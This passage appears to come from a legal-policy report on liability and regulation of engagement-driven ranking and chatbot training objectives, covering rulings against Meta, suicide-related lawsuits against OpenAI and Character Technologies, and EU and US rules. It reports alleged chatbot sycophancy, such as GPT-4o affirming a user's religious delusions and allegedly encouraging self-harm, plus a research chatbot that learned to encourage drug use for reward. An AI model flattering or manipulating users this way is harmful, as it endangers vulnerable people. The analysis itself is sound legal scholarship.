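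The judge agreed with the state that infinite scroll and autoplay, together with like counts and recommendations, facilitate addictive or problematic behaviour in adolescents. But he declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, for two reasons. First, the whole industry uses them and only Meta was in his court, so he feared that restricting them would damage Meta's ability to compete without solving the problem. He thought a legislature or the executive should regulate them for everyone. Second, these features directly affect how people see other users' posts, so an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

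The judge granted no relief on the design or implementation of Meta's ranking algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared granting them to putting the factory in receivership. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because they would directly change how Meta displays content.

Biedscheid's refusal to issue the order is hard to reconcile with his ruling on liability. He had held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state was challenging the effects of Meta's designs and not other people's posts. If that reasoning applies to ranking, Section 230 should not prevent a court from ordering a safer ranking either. One possible answer is that a payment leaves the company free to choose its own formula, while an order dictates one. That answer works better for the First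 Amendment than for Section 230, but only partly, because a large enough payment also pressures a company to change what it shows. Meta can argue on appeal that Biedscheid's reasons for refusing the order also undermine any liability based on ranking.

The objection about vagueness is easier to answer. A state could ask a court to make Meta replace one named formula with another that the company had already tested, and to report specified results. Anyone with access to the code could check whether Meta had complied. Such a request would not be aspirational, though it would still face the objection about speech.

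One of Biedscheid's orders does restrict recommendations. Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them, and it may not recommend minors' private accounts at all. Its models can still predict engagement, but Meta can't make these recommendations even when the prediction is high. Mathematically, this is a constraint on what the system maximises, and it applies however much engagement Meta would gain by breaking it. The rule is measurable and doesn't depend on what any post says, which may be why it succeeded where the broader requests failed.

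To address harm from the ranking of posts, Biedscheid ordered Meta to show new users under 18 an informational screen every day for their first 30 days, covering subjects such as "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm. He also limited minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. The 1% of Facebook's teenage users in the state who used it most had spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The limit should greatly reduce their exposure to the engagement objective, but it does not change the objective.

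He refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state had not clearly said what the monitor would measure or by what standard. But Meta must keep its data tools for outside researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies to use them.

### The states' case in Oakland

The 29 states accused Meta of designing harmful features, deceiving the public about them and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal litigation, had already narrowed the unfair design claim because of Section 230. The states could base it only on filters that alter people's appearance, tools for limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts, and not on ranking. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out those limits on 29 June in its *Order Denying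 Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Evidence about engagement could still support the states' deception claims. In 2021, a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, whether the company's business model was partly to hold more people's attention for longer. She replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". Meta had told the BBC in 2018 that wanting something to be addictive was never a factor in its design process. The states had evidence against such statements, including a document in which an employee worried that pushing for more user sessions gave Meta an incentive to make its product more addictive. They also had testimony that the whole News Feed system was aimed at engagement, and evidence of a company goal to increase time spent by 12%.

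Under this approach, the states had to show that Meta had built its products to encourage compulsive use and had misled people about it. They didn't have to show that another ranking formula would have been safer. The statements at issue were Meta's own, not other people's posts. A company's objective can therefore be important evidence even where Section 230 prevents a court from holding the company liable for the ranking.

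Gonzalez Rogers decided only that a jury could reasonably side with the states. She went further on the privacy claim, ruling it was undisputed that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, but she left for trial whether that law applied to Meta. The trial began in August, and Meta settled in the second week.

### The settlement

Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. They count 52 attorneys general covered by the agreement, including many who had not joined the federal suit. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive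 algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day it was announced. The title's phrase "addictive algorithms" is a little misleading, because she had excluded ranking from the claim about unfair design.

Many of the settlement's main changes for teenagers, as listed by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, resemble those Biedscheid ordered three weeks earlier. The settlement also covers the feed and autoplay, which his order did not.

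| Part of the product | New Mexico judgment | States' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of posts | No change | Teenagers may switch to a non-personalised, chronological feed |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers may switch it off |
| Infinite scroll | No change | No change |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Notifications | Off at night and in school hours, with exceptions | Off at night and in school hours by default |
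| Time on the apps | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default; only a parent can raise it |

For anyone worried about ranking, the main advantage of a settlement is that Meta could agree to changes a court might have had no power to impose. The payment that depends on rivals also addresses Biedscheid's concern about restricting one company alone. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations, Meta must tighten its limits on teenagers' time further.

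The default ranking stays, however, and a teenager gets the chronological feed only by choosing it, unless a parent requires it. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parental controls instead of addressing default algorithms designed to keep children from leaving. Most of the adults whom Gauthier and colleagues studied on X had not chosen a chronological feed. Teenagers who are strongly drawn to the personalised feed, and so perhaps most at risk from it, may be the least likely to give it up.

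The option to switch to a chronological feed doesn't replace one objective with a better one, since a chronological feed has its own faults. It also won't clearly show how the ranking affects teenagers, because they or their parents will decide who switches. Meta could learn much more by first giving the chronological feed to a randomly chosen group.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems and raw data. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor's job is limited to evaluating how Meta carries out the agreed changes. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. With this access, the auditor could compare the effects of two ranking formulas,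 but the reported terms don't require it to.

Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns for children's protection online, argues that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta admits that law enforcers can regulate its designs. The compromise doesn't establish that, because a company may accept a rule to end an expensive trial while still believing that no court could have imposed it.

The size of the payment is also weak evidence about the objective. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, thinks Meta settled because of damaging evidence at the trial and pending legislation in California. Meta also faced privacy claims unrelated to how it ranked posts, and claims for profits made from teenagers. The ranking formula was not among the designs the states could attack as unfair, so their documents about what Meta knew and their proof on privacy probably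 put more pressure on Meta than any argument about the formula.

The settlement does not end the personal-injury and school-district suits, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Lawyers in those cases can use the internal documents that the states and New Mexico brought to light. In the federal litigation, they must still base their claims on something other than the ranking, unless a higher court reverses Gonzalez Rogers.

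## Lawsuits claiming a chatbot was trained to please

Lawsuits over chatbots are less advanced than those over feeds. Judges have ruled on whether some claims may proceed, but the first prominent case settled before anyone decided whether a chatbot's design was defective.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), her main allegation was that personalised chatbot content contributed to his decision to end his life. That allegation is about the chatbot's outputs, so to claim that the product was defective, her lawyers also had to identify something wrong with the app.

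Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas expressed in its replies. *AI Chatbot Product Liability* (2026) describes the decision as a ruling that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both descriptions are defensible because Conway was deciding only whether the complaint could go forward.

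Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected expression, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed either ruling. Conway also never had to decide whether an approval objective is part of the app or part of the ideas it expresses. A company chooses what to reward when it builds the app, but the effects of that choice appear only in the chatbot's words.

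### What the complaints against OpenAI blame

A complaint pleads a training objective if it alleges what OpenAI rewarded during training, but the complaints against the company rarely do so directly. "Sycophantic" describes how a model behaves, and "built for engagement" may describe only what the company hoped to achieve.

| Complaint | Closest it comes to blaming the objective | What else it blames |
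|---|---|---|
| Raine | Engagement-driven design that conflicted with safety | Instructions in the Model Spec, failure to stop dangerous conversations |
| Brooks | Sycophancy | Memory, human-like manner, lack of warnings |
| Irwin | Sycophancy | Memory, human-like manner, behaviour contrary to the Model Spec |
| Doe | A model designed "to never say no" | Particular replies, a restored account, an ignored report |
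| Lines | A model built "to maximize engagement" | Stored personal data, updates, shortened testing |

Lawyers for Brooks, Irwin and others set out a shared theory in their petition to coordinate the cases. In the petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they blame ChatGPT's memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". Memory and constant availability are product features. The other three could come from the training reward, the sample answers OpenAI used in fine-tuning, or the system prompt. The lawyers also describe the cases as involving the same product "and even version". A claim about a training objective would have to identify the version more precisely, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly and could have changed the rewards each time.

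The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, put more weight on missing safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, OpenAI might have prevented the harm without changing any training reward.

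Their amended complaint also blames OpenAI's Model Spec. The May 2024 version told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, though it also said to encourage the user to seek support. OpenAI had said it intended the spec to guide people creating data for RLHF. If raters gave higher scores to replies that kept the conversation going, the instruction became part of the training objective.

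Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes the spec as a safeguard designed to prevent the harms at issue. Jacob Irwin's lawyers would therefore need to show that the model departed from the spec, and a reward that favoured flattery could explain why it did. The Raines may instead need to show that the model followed the spec.

The plaintiff in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) never used the chatbot herself. She alleges that GPT-4o convinced her ex-boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, then wrote pseudo-clinical reports that he used to harass her. She says OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", restored it the next day, and failed to act on her report in November. Her first claim is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person known to be unfit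 to have it, and she could win on that claim without evidence about training.

One of the ex-boyfriend's emails complicates the claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o never to say no. He wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" but had come to accept his findings after thousands of hours of input. If he was right, the chatbot disagreed with him at first. Memory, the accumulated conversation or a model update could explain the change. Training for approval could still have contributed by making the model more likely to give in to a persistent user, but the email alone can't show that.

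In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide in *Carrier v. OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* groups the suit with others alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or aided self-harm. That allegation is about ChatGPT's replies, and her lawyers would need further evidence to trace those replies to a reward used in training.

### OpenAI's answers

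Besides arguing that ChatGPT is a service and so outside strict product liability, OpenAI disputes who or what caused the harm.

Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI's response in the Raine case was that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. OpenAI also said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the logs contain those referrals, they are evidence against any claim that the model simply went along with whatever he wanted. They don't show how it replied the rest of the time, or whether a different training objective would have produced better replies when it mattered most.

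Misuse is a stronger defence against someone who tricked the chatbot into ignoring a safeguard than against someone who sincerely told it what they believed. OpenAI could foresee that some users would hold false beliefs and ask about them. Earlier illness is a separate problem because it may explain both why a person confided in a chatbot and why they were later injured.

OpenAI also relies on warnings. In another case, *Winters*, it pointed to terms of service that tell users not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. *The Warning Label*, by the product liability commentator scenarica, argues that OpenAI thereby concedes it had a duty to warn and borrows from the product law it says does not apply. That goes too far, since a service provider can also have a duty to warn, and defendants often argue that they would win even if the other side were right about the law. A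 more practical weakness of the warning is that a user who knows a chatbot can be wrong may still not know that its training rewarded agreeing with users, if it did.

### Applying the four links to Michael Lines's complaint

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* contains the clearest statement about a training objective of any of these complaints. Lines, who is 34, had a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. He first used ChatGPT for tasks such as meal planning and weightlifting, but by early 2025 he was asking it for spiritual guidance. On 10 February he had a manic episode on a flight, which had to divert to Denver.

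On 1 March, Lines told GPT-4o that he believed he was "the son of man" and worried that this was a delusion. He alleges that the chatbot described his experience as a spiritual awakening and possibly a divine calling, and treated his doubt as part of the journey. He attempted suicide on 28 March and survived. His lawyers say GPT-4o encouraged him that day and failed to direct him to a crisis line when he asked for help.

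| Link | Allegation | What discovery would have to produce | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement | Reward signals and weights for every version Lines used | Engagement was a business aim and not part of the reward |
| Behaviour | GPT-4o confirmed his delusions and kept him talking | Model snapshots, system prompts, stored memories, test results | Other training, the prompt or memory would have produced the same replies |
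| Injury | The replies drove him deeper into delusion | Complete, dated chat logs, to compare with his medical records | His illness would have taken the same course |
| Legal fault | OpenAI knew of the danger and cut testing short | Safety reports, launch decisions, rejected alternatives | No better objective was practical, or a missing safeguard was the real defect |

The first link is the weakest. Lines's lawyers don't identify a reward signal, and OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward in April 2025, about four weeks after his suicide attempt. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the April update. The allegation would be strong if the earlier rewards included return visits or conversation length. If those rewards came only from paid raters, the lawyers would do better to claim that OpenAI used a bad approval objective.

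Lawyers may not get the right records in discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence, unless they ask for them specifically. eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) reports a prediction that plaintiffs will seek safety evaluations, documents about known risks and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Those records could show what OpenAI knew, but not necessarily what it rewarded or what effect a different reward would have had.

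Chat logs are easier to obtain. A judge ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's logs by 17 April 2026, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. For Lines, logs would show GPT-4o's exact replies, but showing why it produced them would require the model itself.

An expert could start with a snapshot of that model, restore the memory and system prompt it had at the time, give it his real conversation up to the message about a delusion, and generate several hundred replies. The expert would then repeat the test with a copy retrained without the disputed reward. This would cost far more than reading logs, but it would test the second link directly.

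Suppose the original model suggests medical help in 10% of its replies and the retrained model in 60%. If Lines expressed doubt five times, the chance of at least one such suggestion would be 41% with the original model and 99% with the retrained one, assuming the replies were independent. In a real conversation they would not be fully independent, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Still, the effect of a modest difference in each reply can become large over weeks of use.

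Lines's history is a serious problem for the third link. His manic episode on the flight came before the replies of 1 March, so those replies can't have caused it. He may have turned to ChatGPT for religious guidance because he was already becoming manic. Earlier conversations might support a broader claim, but his lawyers have a more promising argument about the four weeks after 1 March. He had doubts, had regularly seen medical professionals and was asking for guidance. A reply that took his doubts seriously might have led him back to treatment. His doctors' records could help show how he had responded to such advice before.

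To show that OpenAI was at fault, his lawyers allege that Sam Altman, its chief executive, overruled safety staff and compressed months of testing into one week before GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This would be evidence of carelessness, but the release came ten months before the suicide attempt, and OpenAI had updated the model in between. The lawyers would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the tendency that harmed him, or that OpenAI also tested the later updates badly. Proving a testing failure would still not show that the training objective was the defect.

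A defendant's conduct can be one substantial factor among several, so jurors would not have to exclude every other influence on Lines. They would have to reject the possibility that GPT-4o would have given much the same replies under a different objective, where the main rival causes are memory, the system prompt and earlier training. They would also have to reject the possibility that Lines would have attempted suicide even after different replies, where the main rival cause is bipolar disorder. His claim could still succeed despite the role of memory if stored details became dangerous only because the model had learned to use them to please him.

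### The coordinated cases and the states' suits

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including those of Raine, Brooks and Irwin. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August Judge Ethan Schulman had taken that role and approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. It also lists Microsoft as a defendant.

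The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas to deepen his engagement and failed to end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2026, a year after the GPT-4o rollback, so OpenAI's account of the rollback is weak evidence about the model he used. The family's lawyers will need the training records for a later version.

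Whether ChatGPT is a product was still in dispute in December. None of the coordinated cases had produced a verdict, and no trial date appears to have been set.

A separate wrongful-death case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it in favour of the state proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The same training reward could matter in both kinds of case, even though the medical evidence and the warnings would differ.

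Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that Florida's suit raised similar concerns. The eight states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. As in the states' case against Meta, such evidence can support a deception claim without proof that another objective would have been safer. But if the states want to prove that OpenAI deliberately trained its models to flatter, they will need the same reward records as Lines, and nine state courts may each have to decide whether OpenAI must disclose them.

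## How regulators can treat an objective as the fault

In an earlier example, a ranking formula caused about 12 of 72 girls' eating disorders, and none of the 72 could easily prove that it had caused hers. A regulator doesn't need to identify the 12, because it can usually act on a risk to users as a group, sometimes before anyone has fallen ill. It can also demand a company's records without first suing. It still needs evidence of what the company was maximising, how that changed the product and why the change is dangerous. If the regulator wins, any fine generally goes to the state rather than to the girls who were harmed.

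### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its requirements concern ranking:

- All but the smallest platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, with the reasons for their relative importance.
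- The largest platforms must assess the risks that their recommender systems create, including risks to mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.
- The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.
- The largest platforms must give regulators the data needed to check compliance and, on request, explain how they designed and tested their algorithms. Approved researchers can also request data to study these risks.

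The duty to state parameters reveals less than it may seem to, because a company can truthfully write that it considers likes and comments without giving their weights. Those weights decided whether the angry post or the holiday photo came first. The option without profiling restricts the data a feed uses but not what it maximises, so the feed can still maximise clicks by showing everybody whatever is most popular.

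Regulators come closest to treating an objective as a fault when they enforce the duty to assess and reduce risk. A company can break that duty by failing to examine what its ranking does to people, even if nobody proves an injury. But the violation lies in how the company handled the risk, so a company that studied the risks properly and reduced them effectively could lawfully keep an engagement objective.

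In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines how TikTok carried out this duty in its 2025 risk report. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", so readers can't tell how it rated the danger from repeated recommendations. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, works on videos that the rules allow, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't measure whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

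A regulator with access to a company's experiments could do better. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If those changes altered only the ranking, TikTok had compared two versions of the ranking on a very large number of people. The case also shows why Lubin and colleagues exempted some updates from their universal holdout.

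### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission alleged that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. The case was mainly about features, and the release didn't specify what the recommender should maximise instead.

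The Commission's July findings on Facebook and Instagram were similar. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) emphasises design features, and MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms alongside scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A separate finding against Meta in April concerned children under 13 getting onto its apps.

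On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before, and that the case differed from complaints about notifications or endless scrolling. According to Martin, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition.

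In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on users' explicit preferences, test its algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time to recommend content.

That last demand could mean that TikTok should stop using past viewing time to predict what someone will like, or that it should stop counting the viewing time a video is likely to produce in that video's score. Only the second necessarily changes the objective. If TikTok did only the first, it could still maximise minutes watched by predicting them from likes, searches and the habits of similar users.

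The evidence is also hard to judge from outside. One official said the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm, and the Commission is keeping its specific test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Both positions are reasonable for an investigator, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone compared the feed with one that ignores viewing time, which would be the best evidence that the remedy will work. TikTok's recommendations also depend on likes, so a girl who likes every dieting video might get just as many of them even if the feed ignored viewing time.

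TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a report that ByteDance hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

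A final decision against TikTok could also help injured users, because under the EU's new product liability directive, courts presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the user suffered. TikTok would surely dispute that the Digital Services Act is such a rule.

The same duties may soon apply to chatbots. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. If the designation covers ordinary conversations as well as searches, OpenAI will have to assess whether ChatGPT's approval objective creates a risk to users' mental health.

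### The word "objective" in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

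"Objective" here means an aim concerning people's behaviour. A company can maximise a training objective, such as minutes watched, without wanting to distort anyone's decisions. Because the ban also covers effects, a regulator doesn't have to prove the aim, but the training objective is still useful evidence of it. Rewarding a chatbot for talking users out of cancelling a subscription would suggest an aim to influence their decisions, whereas rewarding a feed for minutes watched would be only weak evidence of such an aim.

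The technique is the harder element to prove, because the words "purposefully manipulative" still apply. In its February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, and mentions RLHF as one way this can happen. On that reading, a commercial version of Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot would be a good candidate, because the chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the few simulated users who rewarded it. A feed that sorts dieting videos by predicted viewing time is a poorer candidate, because showing people what they are likely to watch isn't obviously manipulative or deceptive.

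Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, whatever technique is used. This ban would cover the 15-year-old with the eating disorder because of her age, but probably not a European in Allan Brooks's position, an adult with no history of mental illness.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since that August, breaking them has been punishable by fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the Act's drafters were not thinking of people who form relationships with chatbots.

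### What the Commission has proposed

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 partly to fill that gap. The Act would require companions and general chatbots available to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that emerges only over time. That is a fair question, since the published chatbot trials lasted about a month.

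For social media, Article 9 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would forbid designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Its examples, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, are product features rather than training objectives. A separate provision on recommender systems concerns the objective more directly, but reports of it differ. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. According to Martin, platforms could not rely solely on engagement signals, a much weaker rule.

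The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Parliament has already passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*), so it may want to go further.

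An expert report for the Commission recommended in July that companies be required to show that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). This would do in regulation roughly what *Barker* does for injured Californians, but nobody would have to prove an injury first.

Another law, the Digital Fairness Act, was still forthcoming on 9 November. Malay Mail reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had said in May that the act would target "addictive and harmful design practices" and was due towards the end of the year. Isola expects it to give consumers controls over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which would again leave the objective unchanged.

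### American agencies and states

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. This standard closely resembles the risk-utility test, except that a likely injury is enough.

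An engagement objective could meet that definition, because users can't see the formula or change it. But a company that offers a chronological feed could argue that users who kept the default could have avoided the harm by switching. Requiring companies to offer an alternative may therefore weaken a later claim that the default was unfair. The FTC would answer that a compulsive user, particularly a child, would find it hard to switch. The company could still raise Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses against either the FTC or a private plaintiff.

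A deception claim, like the one in the states' case against Meta, doesn't require proof that the ranking is dangerous. But a company can fix the deception by correcting its statements, without changing the ranking.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of these provisions, but it can order changes and seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models trained on photos without proper consent. Everalbum's fault was in how it obtained and used the data, but the FTC could seek a similar order to retire a chatbot trained on a harmful reward.

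In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test them for harm to children. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Answers about revenue wouldn't reveal the reward signals or their weights, so the FTC would need to request those specifically.

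New York and California have passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors, and both define such a feed mainly by the data it uses. New York's 2024 law, with some exceptions, bars platforms from using information about a minor or their device to rank posts for that minor unless a parent consents. It was to take effect 180 days after the attorney general completed the rules, which she proposed in September 2025. California's similar law survived most of a challenge in the Ninth Circuit, and its requirement that platforms check users' ages starts in January 2027.

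These definitions don't match the suspected fault very well. A feed that uses a teenager's history to protect her sleep would need parental consent, while one that shows every teenager the country's most addictive videos would not. Legislators had a practical reason to define feeds this way, though, because officials can check which data a feed uses more easily than what it maximises. The definitions also avoid an argument over whether an objective is harmful.

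New York's and California's companion chatbot laws mainly require safeguards. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and lets injured people sue. California legislators came closer to regulating the objective in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validating the user over accuracy or the child's safety, or engagement over certain safeguards.

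### Banning an objective, requiring an alternative or capping harm

| Rule | Example | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an objective | The European Parliament's proposed ban on engagement-based ranking for minors | Maximise a substitute that tracks engagement |
| Require an alternative | The DSA's option without profiling | Make the alternative unpleasant or hard to keep |
| Cap measured harm | Lubin and Gilbert's proposal to withdraw changes that leave users worse off than a holdout | Influence the measurement, or move the harm outside it |

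A ban works only if it identifies the objective precisely. Suppose a law forbids ranking videos *solely* by engagement, and an app scores each video by predicted minutes watched plus 0.1 times the predicted chance that the user will approve of it in a survey. A dieting video with 3 minutes and a 20% chance of approval scores 3.02, and a cooking video with 2 minutes and a 90% chance scores 2.09. The app complies with the law, but the dieting video still ranks first. The cooking video would rank first only if the weight on approval were above about 1.4.

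A ban on implicit signals such as viewing time would be stricter, but Facebook could still have kept most of its 2018 formula, which counted deliberate acts such as likes, reshares and comments. To address this, a regulator could ban any formula that produces nearly the same ranking as a pure engagement formula. An auditor can check for this by re-ranking stored posts.

A regulator that requires companies to offer an alternative feed doesn't have to decide which objective is best. The requirement also raises fewer free-speech problems, because the company can still offer the feed it prefers. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back. A regulator can prohibit that kind of obstruction, but stopping a company from neglecting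 the alternative until it is too dull to use is harder. A regulator could instead require the safer feed by default, as New York and California do for minors unless a parent consents.

A cap on measured harm leaves engineers free to find the most efficient way to meet it. Most existing caps limit something easier to count, such as the monthly hours in Judge Biedscheid's order or the hour a day that the KIDS Act would allow children with "mini accounts". In *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, Zweifel-Keegan observes that court-ordered limits like Biedscheid's are often more rigid than the risk-based duties in proposed legislation. Their rigidity makes them easy to enforce, but a company could respond by making each permitted hour more intense.

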